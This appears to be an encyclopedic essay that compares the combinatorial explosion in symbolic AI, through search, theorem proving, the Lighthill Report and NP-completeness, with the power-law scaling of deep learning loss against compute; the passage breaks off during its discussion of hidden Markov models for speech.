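# Combinatorial explosion in symbolic AI and scaling laws in deep learning

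## Two ways in which results depend on computing power

The combinatorial explosion and the scaling laws of deep learning both describe how the results of artificial intelligence (AI) depend on computing power. The combinatorial explosion is the very fast growth in the number of possible combinations as a problem gets larger. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973) singled it out as a general cause of the field's early disappointments. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates a program's results to the resources that went into it. Since 2017, researchers have fitted such formulas to deep learning, the method behind today's language models, and found smooth curves over many orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

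The comparison matters to forecasters because earlier AI booms ended in AI winters, periods when funding for AI research and interest in it fell after high hopes had failed. In an AI winter, pessimism spreads from researchers to the press and then to funders, and serious research stops. The term dates from 1984 and alludes to nuclear winter.

A forecaster who takes the outside view sets aside the details of the present case and asks how similar cases turned out. *Inside outside view*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of someone who expects to finish a project in five days, but whose earlier projects all ended just before the deadline, which this time is 30 days away. A forecaster taking the outside view would predict 30 days for the project and, for AI, probably another winter. Some forecasters reply that deep learning does not belong with the earlier booms, because researchers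 have now measured how much results improve with a given increase in resources. This reply is appealing partly because "explosion" suggests unmanageable demands for resources and "smooth scaling" suggests manageable ones, a contrast that the arithmetic does not support.

### Rules, networks, compute and loss

Symbolic AI applies explicit rules to symbols, usually by searching through possible steps. A theorem prover applies rules of inference to a set of statements until it reaches the statement to be proved. A chess program applies the rules of the game to generate the positions that could follow from the current one, then compares them. Programmers write the rules in a form that people can read.

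Deep learning uses neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit combines numbers from the layer before it and passes on a result. The network's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A network can have many billions of them. A training procedure sets them by comparing the network's output with examples, shifting every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeating this many times.

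Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a program. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. A token is a word or part of a word. Training a network with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens would therefore take about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. Hardware that performed 10^15 operations a second would finish in about 33 hours.

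Loss measures a model's prediction error. For a language model, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. A loss of 3 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among about 20 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 6 to a choice among about 400.

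### Counting an exhaustive search

Suppose a problem has b choices at every step and a program looks d steps ahead. There are b possibilities after one step, b × b after two, and b^d after d. An exhaustive search examines every possibility. The number b is called the branching factor. If the number of choices varies, b is the average.

Chess has a branching factor of about 35. The unit of depth is the ply, one move by one player. Two plies give 1,225 sequences of moves, four give 1.5 million and six give 1.8 billion. A machine that examined a million positions a second would need a second and a half to search four plies, half an hour for six, 26 days for eight and 87 years for ten. (The positions on the way down hardly matter: at b = 35 they add about 3% to the count.)

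The same formula also gives the search depth that a given amount of compute allows. If the compute C is proportional to b^d, the depth d grows logarithmically with compute, as log C / log b. With b = 35, ten times the compute therefore adds log 10 / log 35, or about 0.65 of a ply, whether the program previously searched two plies ahead or twenty.

How much deeper a program can search with more compute depends on the branching factor, b. In Go, where b is about 250, ten times the compute adds only 0.42 of a ply. If a chess program could safely ignore all but six of its 35 moves, the same increase would add nearly 1.3 plies. Rules of thumb that cut down a search in this way are called heuristics. In his reply to Lighthill, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the computer scientist John McCarthy pointed out that AI researchers had known of the explosion from the beginning and used heuristics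 to reduce it.

### A loss curve with a floor

The basic scaling law for loss has this form:

L = E + A·C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the compute, though model size or the amount of data can replace C. E is the loss floor, the loss that would remain however much compute and data were used. A is a positive constant that sets the curve's height above the floor, and the exponent α determines how fast that height shrinks as compute increases. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, uses the same formula with a different symbol for the floor.

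A floor makes sense for language because the preceding words do not determine the next one, so even a perfect model would often fail to predict it. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) interpret E as the entropy of the data, or its built-in randomness, and L − E as the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. They assume that an infinitely large network with unlimited data would match the true probabilities exactly. For language, they could not meaningfully estimate E even with the largest models of the time.

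E, then, is a constant estimated by fitting the formula, and nobody has observed it. It can appear even where theory gives no reason for it. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) studied networks that learn to reproduce their own input. A large enough network of this type can do so perfectly, so the researchers expected no floor on the error, but the formula fitted substantially worse without one. They had a hypothesis about the reason but no full explanation.

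Subtracting E from both sides and taking logarithms gives

log(L − E) = log A − α·log C

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. On logarithmic axes equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so a plot of L − E against C on such axes is straight. A plot of L itself is not: it flattens as the floor comes nearer, and its slope at any point is α multiplied by the share of the loss that still lies above the floor. A wrong guess at the floor therefore produces a wrong exponent, a danger that Zhao also notes.

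If α = 0.05, multiplying the compute by ten multiplies L − E, the part of the loss above the floor, by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.891, a fall of about 11%. Halving L − E takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much. Kaplan and colleagues fitted an exponent of about this size, 0.050, for language models, though their formula had no floor. Fitting the same measurements with a floor above zero would give a larger exponent, which would greatly reduce the compute needed. A halving takes about a thousand times the compute at α = 0.1 and only 32 times at α = 0.2.

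A straight line on such a chart can look like rapid, steady progress. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord objects that this impression comes from the axes. Software stretches them until the line runs from corner to corner, which makes all power laws look alike. Readers have to check the numbers on the axes. On Kaplan and colleagues' compute chart, the loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute grows a millionfold.

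### The price of a step

The two worked examples can stand side by side.

| Compute multiplied by | Extra depth of exhaustive search, b = 35 | Loss above the floor that remains, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 plies | 89% |
| 100 | 1.3 plies | 79% |
| 1,000 | 1.9 plies | 71% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.9 plies | 50% |

In both relationships, computing power must be multiplied to gain a modest improvement. The 35-fold increase that takes a search one ply deeper would lower the loss above the floor by 16%. If anything, returns diminish faster for the loss, because each further 35-fold increase adds another full ply to the search but cuts 16% from a smaller remaining loss. No finite amount of compute brings the total loss down to the floor, E.

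The compute required for exhaustive search grows exponentially with depth. In deep learning, with α = 0.05, the compute required grows polynomially, as the 20th power of accuracy, if accuracy means one divided by the loss above the floor. A computer scientist might object that this makes the two cases different in kind, since the rough boundary between tractable and intractable problems is usually drawn between polynomial and exponential growth. Ord, who makes the same calculation for the whole loss, accepts this but gives it little weight, because the powers that computer scientists meet in practice are rarely higher than 3, and few of them would call a problem tractable if the compute it required grew as the 20th power. The distinction also depends on the choice of unit. If h is the number of times the loss above the floor has halved, the compute required is proportional to 2^(20h), or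 roughly a million to the power h, which has the same form as 35^d but a much larger base.

The contrast between combinatorial explosion and smooth scaling therefore doesn't imply that each improvement in deep learning takes little computing power. If deep learning is an exception to the earlier pattern, it must be for another reason.

The formula b^d gives an exact count of positions, but it doesn't show how much better a program plays when it searches one ply deeper, or how many more theorems a deeper search would prove. Loss is a measured result, though it measures prediction rather than usefulness, and a small change in it can matter a good deal. The fall from 6 to 3, which took a million times as much computing power, is also a fall from about 400 equally likely candidates for the next token to about 20. Henighan and colleagues found something similar when they retrained image-generating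 networks to classify pictures. Classification kept improving with network size, even at sizes where the original loss had almost reached its floor.

By Ord's count, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. At α = 0.05 such an increase removes only about 19% of the loss above the floor, yet Ord agrees that both steps brought a very perceptible leap. He objects that one would expect such a leap from 70 times the resources. But he also allows that financial returns could grow much faster than the technical measures, so an expensive step might still be worth its price. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply on LessWrong, raises the possibility of thresholds, where a $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not, but leaves open whether such thresholds exist.

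The breadth of the task may also matter. An extra ply of chess search helps only with chess, whereas almost any intellectual task can be posed in text, which Ord regards as a key reason why scaling language models worked at all. A model that predicts text better may improve at many tasks from a single training run. However, loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a lower loss does not show which tasks have improved.

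Results also depend on the supply of inputs. A method that needs steeply rising amounts of compute can keep improving as long as its developers can keep buying more. Ord thinks this impressed early believers in scaling such as Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who saw a great deal of room to increase spending. He cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that training compute has grown about fourfold a year, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. At fourfold a year, compute grows about a millionfold in ten years. The same growth would deepen an exhaustive chess search by about 0.4 of a ply a year.

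Better algorithms shorten the wait to between five and six years if both trends hold, but in Ord's view they lower only the constant in front of the formula and leave the exponent unchanged. A good search heuristic can do more, because it reduces b itself. Growth in inputs is also limited by money, electricity, chip production and training data. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord said that developers had already halved the error once, with a millionfold increase in compute. He said a second halving would take another millionfold increase, and with a third "probably it's game over".

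## Search programs and Lighthill's diagnosis, 1950–1974

Before any computer had played a game of chess, the mathematician Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) estimated how much computation an exhaustive search would take. Records of master games showed that a player typically has about 30 legal moves. A move by White and a reply by Black give about 1,000 possibilities, so a game of 40 such pairs gives about 10^120. Shannon wrote that a machine working through one of these lines of play every microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move. (The correct figure is about 10^106 years, but the search is impractical either way.) A dictionary listing the best move for every position would need roughly 10^43 entries.

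Shannon proposed instead that the machine look a few moves ahead and estimate how good each resulting position was. His sample formula gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracts half a point for each badly placed pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available, then subtracts the opponent's total, calculated the same way. He described the weights for badly placed pawns and legal moves as his own rough estimates.

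Because the opponent also chooses moves, the program has to work backwards from the final positions rather than aim for the highest score, a procedure now called minimax. In Shannon's small example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, giving nine final positions. Black will pick the reply with the lowest score, which is +1, −7 or −6 depending on White's move, so White should play the move worth +1.

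Looking three moves ahead for each side, or six plies, takes about 10^9 evaluations. At a microsecond each, a speed that Shannon thought very optimistic, the machine would spend more than 16 minutes on every move and still play weakly. He preferred a selective program, which would follow checks, captures and threats a long way and ignore pointless moves. Because the possibilities grow a thousandfold with every pair of moves, he wrote, "a little selection goes a long way". When the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess masters to think aloud, one master considered only 44 positions before choosing a move.

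Shannon also remarked that a programmer could easily adjust the strength of play by changing the depth of the search. This claim relates results to resources, but he had no program to test it on and did not estimate how much strength another ply would add.

### Pruning without losing the best move

Shannon's kind of selection may discard the best move. Alpha–beta pruning, which several groups developed independently from the 1950s onwards, avoids this risk. Suppose that in Shannon's example the program has examined all three replies to White's first move and found that the move is worth +1. The first reply it examines to the second move scores −7. Black could choose that reply, so the second move is worth at most −7. It cannot beat +1 whatever the other two replies are worth, so the program skips them. If the −6 reply to the third move also comes up first, the program examines five final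 positions instead of nine and still finds the best move.

The savings grow with the depth of the tree. To prove that White can secure a certain score, a program needs only one good move at each of White's turns, but it must check every reply by Black. Only Black's turns multiply the number of positions, so a tree with branching factor b and even depth d requires b^(d/2) final positions. To prove that White can do no better, the program needs one good reply by Black to every move by White, which requires another b^(d/2). The two sets share one position, so the program must examine at least 2b^(d/2) − 1 final positions in total.

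For chess, with b = 35 and a depth of eight plies, this is about 3 million positions, against 2.3 trillion for exhaustive search. At a million positions a second, the search would take three seconds instead of 26 days. The effective branching factor drops from 35 to its square root, about 5.9, and ten times the compute now adds 1.3 plies instead of 0.65. Growth is still exponential, though. The program also reaches this best case only if it examines the strongest move first in every position, which would require identifying those moves before the search. If it examines the weakest moves first, alpha–beta prunes nothing. Programmers therefore used heuristics to order the moves, such as trying captures first. A poor ordering slows the search but cannot change the score it returns.

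### Proving theorems

The number of possible steps grows in the same way in theorem proving, even though there is no opponent. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) described the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs in elementary symbolic logic. Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw worked at the RAND Corporation, and Herbert Simon at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. Their computer performed about 15,000 operations a second.

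The Logic Theorist worked backwards from the statement it had to prove. To prove "p implies p", it first searched for a known theorem that would yield the statement by substituting for variables, and found none. Later it found the known theorem "p implies (p or p)". Proving "(p or p) implies p" would then complete a chain from p to p. That statement was an axiom, so the proof was complete. Each attempt could add more statements to prove, so the list of subproblems grew during the search. To keep the list manageable, the program compared the shapes of formulas and tried substitutions only in theorems that resembled its target, about one in ten.

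In the main experiment, the program tried to prove 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on logic, in the book's order. It could use each theorem it proved in later proofs. It proved 38. About half the proofs took less than a minute each, most of the rest took one to five minutes, and a few took 15 to 45 minutes. The time rose sharply, "perhaps exponentially", with each additional step in a proof.

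These figures come close to a measured relationship between computing time and proofs found. Roughly 19 theorems took no more than a minute each, and a limit of 45 minutes brought the total to 38, so allowing 45 times as long per theorem about doubled the number of proofs. Newell and colleagues wanted to show that the program solved problems much as people do, and did not use their results to measure this relationship. The 52 theorems would also have been an unreliable basis for a curve, because they varied in difficulty and the program's success with one depended on which others it had already proved.

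That dependence was strong. With all the earlier theorems available, the program proved theorem 2.12 in one step and about ten seconds. With only the axioms, it failed. When the researchers added one useful theorem to the axioms, it found a three-step proof in 15 minutes. But a larger stock of theorems could also slow the search. Theorem 2.48 took 15 minutes with the axioms and a single earlier theorem, but 45 minutes with all the earlier theorems, because the program explored so many dead ends. Extra knowledge can shorten a proof, which lowers d, but it also adds possible inferences at each step, which raises b.

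The researchers estimated that their best exhaustive method would have needed hundreds or thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes. The logician Hao Wang did far better with systematic procedures designed for logic, not to imitate people. In *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960), he reported that an IBM 704 had proved 220 theorems of the same elementary kind in three minutes. His programs also covered a more expressive part of logic, and together they handled nearly 400 theorems of *Principia*. The running times are not directly comparable because the computers differed, but the gap suggests that one exhaustive method's failure is weak evidence that another will fail. Wang expected machines to prove difficult new theorems in the not too remote future.

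Newell, Shaw and Simon's next program, the General Problem Solver, separated the method of search from the subject matter. It used means–ends analysis, which looks for an operation that reduces the difference between the present situation and the goal. If that operation is not yet possible, making it possible becomes a subgoal. A traveller does the same when she decides to cover a distance by plane and then works out how to reach the airport. This Could Be Important's *Allen Newell* traces this heuristic, along with working backwards, to the way humans solve problems. According to National Academies Press' *Allen Newell*, the General Problem Solver set the pattern for AI research for almost a decade.

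In 1965 the logician J. A. Robinson introduced a different general method, resolution, which reduces logical proof to one rule. The program writes every statement as a clause, a list of alternatives of which at least one must be true. If one clause contains an alternative and another contains its denial, the program may merge the two clauses and drop that pair. To prove a statement, it adds the statement's denial to the axioms and looks for a contradiction. For example, to prove that Socrates is mortal, the program starts with the clauses "x is not human, or x is mortal" and "Socrates is human", and adds the denial "Socrates is not mortal". It substitutes Socrates for x in the first clause and merges the result with the second, which leaves "Socrates is mortal". This contradicts the denial and completes the proof.

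Resolution is complete, meaning that a systematic search will eventually find a proof of any statement that follows from the axioms. But the search can take a very long time, because each new clause can combine with all the others. Suppose a program starts with ten clauses and every pair yields one new clause. It has 55 clauses after one round, 1,495 after two and more than 1.1 million after three. In practice most pairs yield nothing, but the pool can still grow very fast, and most of the new clauses are irrelevant to the goal.

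### Guiding a search with an estimate

Many other problems come down to finding the shortest path through a network, where each point is a possible situation and each link is an allowed step. A program can spread out evenly from the start until it meets the goal. In 1968 Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael, at the Stanford Research Institute, published a more economical method, A* (pronounced "A star"). For each point n that the program reaches, it calculates

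f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the length of the path so far and h(n) is an estimate of the distance still to go. The program always continues from the point with the lowest f.

On a road map, the straight-line distance to the destination can serve as h. No road is shorter than the straight line, so this estimate never exceeds the true distance. When h never overestimates, the first complete path that A* selects is a shortest one. If a shorter path existed, some unfinished part of it would have a lower f, and A* would have continued from there first. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael also proved that, given a further condition on h, no equally reliable method using the same information can generally examine fewer points.

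On an empty grid with the goal ten squares straight ahead, a search that spreads evenly covers 181 squares before reaching that distance. A* covers 11, including the start and the goal, if h is the number of steps remaining. But the theorem does not provide h. If h is zero everywhere, A* also spreads evenly. Where paths branch at every step, the search usually still grows exponentially if h is wrong by a fixed percentage.

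### The predictions of 1958

Simon delivered the best-known forecast of the period at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh in November 1957. Simon and Newell published the text as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). They made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Another would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about programs. They expected machines to handle the same range of problems as the human mind later, but still in "a visible future".

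The grounds they gave were the speed of research and a list of recent programs, according to long extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). One program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, and the Logic Theorist had found proofs. Others designed small electric motors, composed music or played a fair game of checkers, and several could play rudimentary chess. Simon warned his audience that successful examples of heuristic programs were "still very few".

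The speech listed first successes, which showed what was possible, but it gave no series of results over time or computing power from which to calculate a rate of improvement. The closest thing to such a trend in Simon and Newell's own work was discouraging. If each extra step tripled the time the Logic Theorist needed, a proof ten steps longer would take about 59,000 times as long, and important new theorems tend to have long proofs. Simon and Newell could answer that their research aimed to slow this growth with better heuristics, but they had no measurements of how fast heuristics were improving.

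Psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticized the speech, according to the decision researchers Gigerenzer and Goldstein. A chess player quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* had read about the chess program that Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote at RAND, and assumed the speech's prediction about chess was based on it. The player laughed, "because I knew too much about chess". The prediction came true in 1997, thirty years late.

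### What Lighthill meant by the explosion

By 1972 Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, was receiving so many applications for AI research that it struggled to judge them. It asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's opinion. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The council published his survey in 1973 with comments by the psychologist Stuart Sutherland, the computer scientist Roger Needham, and two members of Edinburgh's AI community, Christopher Longuet-Higgins and Donald Michie. McCarthy, at Stanford, wrote a review dated March 1974.

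Lighthill approved in principle of work on practical automation and on computer models of the nervous system. He saw little value in the work between these two areas, which he labelled "building robots" and took to include general problem solving and computer chess. He charged that researchers had failed to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion, by which he meant the growth in the number of ways to group the elements of a knowledge base, under given rules, as the base gets larger.

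Lighthill's definition differs a little from counting the branches of a chess tree, because the stock of knowledge grows rather than the depth. A hundred facts can form 161,700 groups of three, and a thousand facts can form about 166 million. Sutherland, in his reply, returned to the more familiar b^d count of paths. The two versions are connected in a theorem prover, where more facts allow more inferences at each step. If ten times as many facts allow ten times as many inferences at each step, a search three steps deep becomes a thousand times as large.

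The Logic Theorist had shown that added knowledge could hinder a search, as Lighthill described, but could also help, since a well-chosen theorem let it complete in a few minutes a search that had otherwise failed. Lighthill's definition covers only the hindrance. Yet one of his main findings was that programs succeeded when their programmers had built in a great deal of detailed knowledge about the problem. His example was Dendral, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from their mass spectra. The two observations are compatible if success depends on how a program uses its knowledge as well as how much it has, which was roughly his critics' position.

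McCarthy replied that the combinatorial explosion was no recent discovery, and Shannon's calculation supports him. So does the Logic Theorist, whose design makes sense only as a response to the problem. But Lighthill had written of a failure to recognise the explosion's implications, and there is more evidence for that narrower charge. Simon and Newell understood the limits of exhaustive search, yet they predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. McCarthy conceded that some people had been "briefly over-optimistic" about general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems. He also complained that the inventors of general schemes such as the General Problem Solver had published predictions that failed because the schemes could not hold as much knowledge as expected.

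### Theorems, speech and a table-top world

Lighthill made this point most forcefully about theorem proving. He wrote that mathematical logic had raised great hopes in the 1950s and early 1960s because it offered procedures guaranteed to find a proof if one existed. But those most involved now admitted, he wrote, that combinatorial explosion rapidly cancelled out any advantage from greater computer power. He made the same complaint about resolution, which had good algorithms of limited practical use.

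"Cancelled" is a fair word for long proofs. If a program faces ten possible inferences at each step, a computer a thousand times as fast lets it find proofs only three steps longer, which helps little when the theorem needs fifty. But the claim covers unguided search, and Lighthill's critics agreed with him about that. Sutherland thought AI would be a dull subject if a computer could produce intelligent behaviour through huge random searches. They disagreed about guided search. Lighthill doubted that heuristics would cope with large knowledge bases. Sutherland called this "almost an act of faith" and said nobody could yet know what heuristics would achieve, or how soon. Sutherland's position was the more careful one on the evidence of 1972, and some logic problems that looked hopeless then later became manageable.

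For speech, Lighthill reported success only with very small vocabularies and called the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech wholly wasted. He thought a program might learn to recognise words from more and more speakers, but only with a vocabulary about the size of the ten decimal digits, and he blamed combinatorial explosion for this limit. This diagnosis is hard to follow, because the time needed to compare a single spoken word with a list grows only in proportion to the list's length. The explosion arises when words run together into sentences. A ten-word vocabulary gives 100,000 possible five-word sequences, and a thousand-word vocabulary gives 10^15. Lighthill did not separate the two cases or give any figures, and speech programs passed his limit within a few years.

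Machine translation had been the most notorious disappointment, and the US National Academy of Sciences had reached much the same conclusion in a 1966 review. Needham agreed that it had failed as a technology and that understanding text was a prime example of combinatorial explosion. But he thought Lighthill and Sutherland both underrated what the research had produced. Machine translation researchers had already studied heuristics for shortening searches through large collections of word meanings, and they had learned early that a program cannot finish analyzing a sentence's grammar before starting on its meaning.

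The hardest case for Lighthill was a working program by Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It conversed in English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. It carried out commands to stack blocks, queried commands that were ambiguous or impossible, and answered questions about what it had done. Lighthill admired Winograd's thesis and devoted a postscript to it because it had revived hopes for the whole field.

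Lighthill objected that Winograd's program depended on the smallness of its world. Winograd needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming for a slow conversation on this one subject, and the program could resolve ambiguities by theorem proving only because there was so little to reason about. A command such as "put the block in the box on the table" has more than one reading. One phrase like "in the box" after the object allows two grammatical structures, three phrases allow 14, and six allow 429. If the table holds only one block that fits a reading, the program can check the facts and choose. Lighthill concluded that the combinatorial explosion would severely obstruct any extension to a much wider subject.

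Sutherland answered that Winograd's program was not an isolated success, because it drew on ten years of work on grammar and programming languages. He added that others had built more flexible languages in the two years since. One of them let a program examine why a procedure had failed before choosing the next, whereas older languages only backed up and tried again. This would make a search less blind, but Sutherland gave no example of a program that could converse about a larger world. Longuet-Higgins thought a working model of language comprehension was AI's most impressive achievement so far, but he did not discuss the size of the program's world.

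### Borrowed knowledge

Lighthill used "heuristic" in his own sense, to describe a program that stored and used a large amount of knowledge taken from human experience. He therefore counted the success of heuristics as a setback for the more ambitious claims of AI. For example, a program that found paths through a network needed a person to supply an estimate of how near each point was to the goal, which A* calls h.

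Lighthill's main illustration was chess. After 25 years of work, the best programs played like experienced amateurs in English county clubs, and masters beat them easily. He argued that the programs' intelligence came from the human skill built into the formula for scoring positions, while the computer looked a few moves ahead, quickly and reliably, as instructed.

McCarthy disputed this, citing experience with actual programs. The first chess programmers had also assumed that the scoring formula mattered most, but experiments had shown that the choice of which moves to examine mattered more. Programs usually went wrong because they had failed to examine a line of play, and newer programs often had simpler formulas than older ones. Still, McCarthy did not think better searching would be enough for master-level chess. He expected that a program would also need to recognise patterns on the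 board easily and flexibly. He would not say when this would happen, though he had bet £250 that programs would improve on amateur play by 1978. Both men were making claims about what limited a program's strength, but researchers did not begin plotting strength against search depth until later in the decade.

Sutherland thought Lighthill had missed the purpose of the research when he questioned whether borrowed knowledge counts as intelligence. One of the scientific goals was to find out how to express knowledge so that it guides a search, wherever the knowledge came from. Sutherland granted that the larger problem of writing a program that could create its own heuristics had no solution in sight.

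Needham, who broadly shared Lighthill's conclusions, asked whether there were any general principles for using heuristics. He described a heuristic as a guess about where to look that usually gives a sensible result, such as going to London first when travelling from Cambridge to Edinburgh. Lighthill suspected that no general principles existed. Needham cited at least one, the Hart–Nilsson–Raphael theorem about A*, but doubted there was much more to find. Michie was more hopeful and listed other results, including alpha–beta pruning, theorems on guided search and the General Problem Solver's method of generating subproblems.

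These results refute the suspicion that nothing general existed. They only partly answer Lighthill's main worry, because alpha–beta needs a good guess at the order of moves and A* needs a good estimate of distance. The theorems show how to use such knowledge well once it is available. They don't show how much more knowledge a harder problem needs, or how fast performance rises as the knowledge or the computer improves.

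### A dispute without a curve

Neither Lighthill nor any of the five who answered him cited a measurement of how a program's performance varied with its computing resources. Lighthill asserted that the combinatorial explosion cancelled out the gains from faster machines, but he did not compare a program's performance on two machines or under two time limits. To show what AI had to compete with, he cited an automatic landing system for aircraft, built with conventional control engineering, for which the authorities had demanded a failure rate below one in ten million. That rate is the only precise performance figure in his survey.

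Lighthill's critics could have answered him by showing that performance rose with computing power, but they judged success in other ways. Michie wanted the council to judge AI researchers by whether they advanced programming and tested more expressive languages. Longuet-Higgins valued programs as precise theories of human thought, whose faults show up as soon as someone runs them. McCarthy was harsher about his own field, diagnosing a "look ma, no hands" disease in which someone makes a computer do a new thing and publishes the fact without explaining how the program works. He also disliked seeing the scores of computer chess tournaments printed as if the programs were human players, and asked for an analysis of why a program had missed a move. Plotting scores against computing power would not have provided that analysis, but it would have helped to settle his dispute with Lighthill about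 the future of computer chess.

Lighthill relied on the track record of earlier forecasts rather than on a trend. Respected scientists had written to him that all-purpose machine intelligence was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000. He thought it wise to compare past predictions with actual results before believing new ones, an approach now called the outside view. Sutherland replied that the failure of wild forecasts has no bearing on the merit of the work done. He was right about that, but a funding body had to predict future results, and the record of past predictions was relevant evidence.

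In June 1973 Lighthill debated his findings with Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory at the Royal Institution in London, and the BBC televised the debate. According to an overview in the online edition of the Lighthill symposium, his report caused a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. Britain next attempted a major effort in September 1982, starting with a review meeting whose findings became part of the government-backed Alvey Programme.

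## How later methods dealt with the explosion, 1971 to the present

Shortly before Lighthill wrote his survey, theorists began to work out which problems might force a program into an exponential search. They started with the satisfiability problem, or SAT, which asks whether the variables in a logical formula can each be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. With n variables there are 2^n possible settings, about a million for 20 variables and about 10^30 for a hundred. But checking a proposed setting is easy, because a program only has to put in the values and evaluate the formula.

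Cook (1971), in *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures*, proved that SAT is in a sense the hardest of the problems for which a program can check a proposed answer in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Cook showed how to describe the checking program's run as a formula. One variable might stand for "square 7 of the memory holds a 1 at step 12" and another for "the machine is reading square 7 at step 12". Further conditions require each step to follow from the one before and the last step to accept the answer. The formula is satisfiable exactly when an acceptable answer exists, and it is only polynomially longer than the original problem, so a fast method for SAT would give a fast method for all the others.

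Leonid Levin introduced the same concept independently, according to *A Brief History of NP-Completeness, 1954–2012* (Johnson, 2012). The next year, *Reducibility Among Combinatorial Problems* (Karp, 1972) showed how widely the concept applied. Its examples included colouring a network so that neighbouring points differ, and finding a round trip that visits every point once. Theorists call such problems NP-complete, and a fast method for any one of them would solve them all. Every general method known at the time needed a search whose worst-case time grew exponentially. Karp wrote in the paper's opening lines, reprinted in Computational Complexity's *Favorite Theorems* (2005), that his theorems "strongly suggest, but do not imply" that the difficulty is real, and nobody has yet proved that it is. He later estimated, in *P Versus NP*, that the class includes thousands of problems, among them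 most combinatorial problems that arise in practice.

The theory separates two kinds of growth that Lighthill's definition of the explosion combined. The number of groups of three facts grows polynomially, as the cube of the number of facts, while the number of groups of any size grows exponentially, as 2^n for n facts. For a thousand facts, 2^n is about 10^301.

### Planning, and what a worst case means

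Planning is closer to what the General Problem Solver was meant to do. In STRIPS, a planning language from the Stanford Research Institute, each action has preconditions that must hold before it and effects that hold after it. A planner looks for a sequence of actions from the present situation to the goal. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. This makes it at least as hard as the NP-complete problems and probably harder. One reason planning is hard is that even the shortest plan can be exponentially long. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, for example, takes more than a million moves.

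Bylander also looked for restrictions that make planning easy. A slightly modified blocks world, much like Winograd's table top, is one of the easy cases, because a planner can put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. Finding the shortest plan for stacking blocks, however, is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Only one of the easy plan-finding cases that Bylander identified seemed simple to solve by means–ends analysis, the General Problem Solver's method, and in that case actions had no preconditions. He concluded that the results were "not encouraging for domain-independent planning".

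But these results concern only the hardest inputs. If P ≠ NP, no program can solve every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. Cook and Mitchell (1997), in *Finding Hard Instances of the Satisfiability Problem*, point out that this only means any algorithm will take infeasibly long on infinitely many inputs. Those inputs may be rare or contrived. A delivery company, for example, needs good routes only through its own road network. Bylander also accepted heuristics that solve most instances as a valid approach, but he set them aside because he was studying guarantees.

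In 1971 Cook could not find a series of formulas on which Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam's procedure, the best-known practical method for SAT, needed more than polynomial time. Karp wrote in his introduction to a later reprint of his own paper that the surprising success of many heuristics "remains a mystery".

### Finding one sentence among 10^100

Speech is a good test of Lighthill's diagnosis because he claimed specifically that learning would work only for tiny vocabularies. Although the number of possible utterances explodes, a program can find the most probable one without listing them all, provided the probabilities have a convenient form.

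Suppose a recogniser cuts a recording into T = 50 slices, and each slice could belong to any of N = 100 states, such as the beginning or middle of a particular speech sound. There are N^T = 100^50 = 10^100 possible sequences of states. In a hidden Markov model, the probability of a sequence is the product of numbers for how well each state fits the sound in its slice and how likely each state is to follow the previous one.

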